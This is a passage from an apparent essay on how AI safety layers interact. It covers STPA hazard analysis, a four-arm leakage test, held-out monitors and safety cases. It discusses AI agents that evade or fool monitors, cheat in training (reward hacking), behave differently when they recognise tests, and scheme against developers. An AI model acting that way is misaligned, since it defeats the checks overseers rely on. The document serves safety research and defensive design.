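In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) give analysts prompts for finding AI-specific causes. They stress that harm can occur when every component behaves as intended. Their work covers a simple control system in operation, and they say it doesn't yet fully address multiple agents or AI systems that modify their own training.

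Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) conducted a broader analysis in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, using public documents to model a typical developer with an AI coding agent. Using STPA, they found that staff might order a shutdown correctly but too late. Published accounts mention a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. An agent that acts every ten seconds would complete 180 actions in that time.

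They also used FRAM, a method for finding how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a hazard. The same policies govern the developers, the agent, code review and monitoring. If managers gradually relax those policies to save time, all four can weaken together, and problems that one check used to catch may pass every check. Replacing the model can cause a more sudden failure, because the monitors are still calibrated to the old one.

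These are plausible hazards, and the first resembles the decay Rasmussen described in other industries. But Carlucci and colleagues worked from descriptions of how the safeguards should operate, and they say they have not confirmed that any of the patterns occur in practice. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it may miss an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

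### Objections to STPA

STPA doesn't estimate probabilities. A company can use it to learn that an agent might persuade an auditor, but not how often this would happen. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, follows Leveson in treating such probabilities as unknowable. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their hazards because estimates made without operating data would look more precise than they are.

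This is a good reason not to invent a number for an unprecedented disaster, but a weaker one for not measuring how often a filter misses a known kind of request, since a company can test that thousands of times. STPA is most useful for identifying which interactions to test, but it can't show that an added layer's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

The results also depend on who does the analysis. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) warns that experts' subjective opinions can make STPA inconsistent or biased. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* reports only weak to moderate stability and accuracy for three methods, including STPA. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards, but argue that the method records each judgement so others can check it.

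*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly to guide beginners and partly to expose gaps. A company could also have two teams work separately and then investigate every hazard that only one team found.

Other methods depend on judgement too. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants using STPA scored 12% higher on effectiveness than those who listed the ways each part could fail, and 21% higher than those who worked backwards from an accident through combinations of failures. They also took 22 minutes longer than the first group and 28 minutes longer than the second. The extra time seems reasonable for analysing a system whose failures could be serious.

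Language models could reduce the cost of hazard analysis, but they can also introduce errors. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted hazard analysis tool, on the grounds that the tool itself affects safety. If the tool shares a base model with the safeguards, it may overlook the same dangers they do.

### The four-arm test

Once analysts suspect that two layers interact, the developer can test the system in four arrangements: with neither layer, with A alone, with B alone, and with both. The interaction ratio compares the results:

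interaction ratio = leakage(both) × leakage(none) ÷ (leakage(A) × leakage(B))

If the layers fail independently and neither changes anything else, the ratio is 1. A ratio above 1 means that more harmful cases get through than independence predicts, and a ratio below 1 means that fewer do.

The table applies the test to two of the invented examples above. In the second example, the penalty is the training that gave flagged cheating a score of zero.

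| | Filter (A) and reviewer (B) | Monitor (A) and penalty (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage with neither | 1,000 | 100 |
| Leakage with A alone | 125 | 5 |
| Leakage with B alone | 160 | 60 |
| Leakage with both | 60.5 | 60 |
| Interaction ratio | 3.0 | 20 |
| Highest ratio from overlap alone | 6.25 | 1.7 |

The filter and reviewer are both worth having despite their ratio of 3, because together they leak 60.5 requests, fewer than either leaks alone. The monitor and penalty together leak 60 cheats, while the monitor alone would leak 5, so adding the penalty has made the system much worse.

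The last row helps identify the cause. If two layers merely miss the same cases, the pair can't miss more than the better layer does alone, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the higher of the two miss rates. The ratio for the filter and reviewer is below that limit, so overlap could explain their result. The ratio for the monitor and penalty is far above their limit, so at least one layer must have changed the other or the cases it faces.

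A ratio below the limit doesn't rule out such changes. The developer can learn more by running the same cases in every arrangement and recording which ones get through. If each layer stops a case alone but the two together let it through, that is evidence of degradation or a new failure path. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the developer has to repeat each case several times before drawing that conclusion.

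The test also needs to produce enough leaks for a precise estimate. If each arrangement were tested on a separate set of 1,000 requests, the 95% range for the filter and reviewer's ratio would be roughly 2.2 to 4.2. If two layers each missed 1% of requests independently, both would miss the same request only about once in 10,000, so the developer would need about 100,000 requests to expect ten joint misses. Harder test cases produce more leaks, but the result applies only to hard cases.

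Safety training takes more work and compute to test than a filter, because the developer can't switch it off and may have to train another version of the model. Tests on small models can reveal harmful interactions early, though an interaction may be stronger or weaker in a large model.

### Testing again after adaptation

The first result can become misleading once attackers learn about the layers. In the filter example, if attackers start disguising half of their requests, leakage with both layers rises from 60.5 to 282.5. The interaction ratio still falls from 3 to about 1.7, because the filter alone would now leak 425 and the reviewer alone 400. A company that tracked only the ratio would think the layers were working together better, although almost five times as many harmful requests were getting through.

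Replaying those new attacks in every arrangement can't show whether the filter itself led attackers to use more disguises. To find out, the developer can give each arrangement its own team of attackers, with the same time, money and skill, and let each team adapt to the layers it faces.

Models can also change how they respond to tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they didn't accurately measure how often models respected warnings.

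New abilities can also expose failures that existing tests don't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use. A four-arm test on short tasks would be weak evidence about such a model, even if the layers had not changed.

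### Design measures

A held-out monitor, whose results never reach training, is the most direct way to meet the safety constraint in the coding example. Staff can compare its flags with those from the monitor they use for patching. If the patching monitor's flags disappear while the held-out monitor's continue, the model has probably learned to evade the patching monitor.

Even if a monitor never contributes to a training score, it is no longer fully held out once staff use it to choose which model to release. Suppose every training run produces a model that still cheats, and the monitor misses this in 5% of runs. If staff retrain each time the monitor flags a model and release the first one that passes, there is a 40% chance that a cheating model passes within ten runs. Staff should count how often they use the monitor this way and eventually replace it.

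The company can't ignore a serious warning just to keep the monitor independent. It should investigate and fix the problem, then use a fresh check to judge the result.

Leading models share many blind spots, so building the held-out monitor on a different base model helps mainly against a bad update or poisoned dataset. The developer should choose the monitor based on what it catches that the other layers miss, rather than on who made it.

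Automated checks on what graders can read probably give the most benefit for the effort of these measures. A program can change the reasoning in a recorded attempt while keeping everything else the same, run the grader again, and report any change in the score beyond its normal variation. If graders can read the reasoning in 0.01% of attempts, the program has to check about 30,000 random attempts for a 95% chance of including one of them. Testing every type of training task before use works better, since one faulty task may expose the reasoning in all of its attempts. These checks can't stop pressure on the final answers from also affecting the reasoning.

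Retesting every layer whenever one changes would catch many problems, but testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Five layers have 32 possible combinations, and ten have 1,024. The developer can instead test the full stack and then test it with each layer removed in turn, which takes six arrangements for five layers and shows whether each layer still helps. Four-arm tests can be reserved for pairs identified through STPA as likely to interact.

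Redesigning a system to remove a hazard is sometimes better than adding another layer. *Unsafe at any AUC* notes that in STAMP, such a redesign is the best kind of safety measure because it can reduce both risk and complexity. The paper argues that added controls can also help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it. It is still unclear whether STAMP works well for AI.

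### Evidence for a safety case

A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says a safety case should cover the system from development through use after deployment. Mylius shows how to build a safety case from an STPA by arguing that the company has prevented each loss, hazard and unsafe control action, and then giving evidence that it has dealt with each loss scenario.

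Suppose a company has two layers that each miss 1% of harmful cases and wants to claim that only 0.01% get past both. Before multiplying the rates, it has to establish several things:

- It measured each layer inside the complete system, after any training or other changes that came with the added layer.
- It measured the second layer on cases that the first had missed. To be 95% confident that the second misses no more than 1% of those, it needs about 300 such cases without a single miss. Finding them would take about 30,000 harmful test cases.
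- The tests reflect the number and kinds of harmful cases expected in use, including attacks by people who have had time to adapt.
- No shared fault, such as an outage that disables both layers at once, is common enough to undermine the result.
- The added layer does not cause comparable harm during ordinary work.

If the company can't establish these points, it should report the measured leakage of the whole system instead. Using the better layer's 1% leakage rate is safer than multiplying the two layers' rates, but only if adding the other layer has not weakened the better one or created new harm.

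OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. Each time, it judges whether the "combined protections are sufficient" for the model's abilities and access. It also measures monitorability during training, tests its containment with teams of its strongest models, and trains its leading models without live internet access.

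Judging the protections together is the right approach, and measuring monitorability during training could reveal one layer damaging another. But a judgement that the protections are sufficient is only as reliable as the tests behind it. OpenAI had been cautious about this two months earlier, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

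The September guidelines addressed some known interactions. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend that developers hide a model's reasoning from automated graders, track whether models recognise tests, and adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. Graders would not penalise exploits they failed to detect, so developers would still need a held-out check.

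thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This would be useful evidence about the stack, since a blocked attempt means that one layer worked after an earlier one had failed.

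Outside assessors may be able to check some of the evidence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, including METR and Apollo Research, though with less access than its chief executive had promised. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make: training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, strong tests found no tendency to do so, the model never tried to do so during internal use, and monitors would detect any reasoning about subversion.

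These claims depend on one another. If training taught the model to hide its reasoning, monitors might miss an attempt at subversion, and a clean record of internal use would be weak evidence of safety. Assessors should investigate the training and the monitoring before giving much weight to the absence of incidents.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to letting companies continue whenever auditors accept their safety cases. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so commercial pressure could reduce the process to a formality. This is a serious objection to treating today's safety cases as permission to proceed, but a weaker one to requiring the evidence, because an auditor who asks how often the second layer misses what the first layer missed can at least find out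 whether anyone has measured it.
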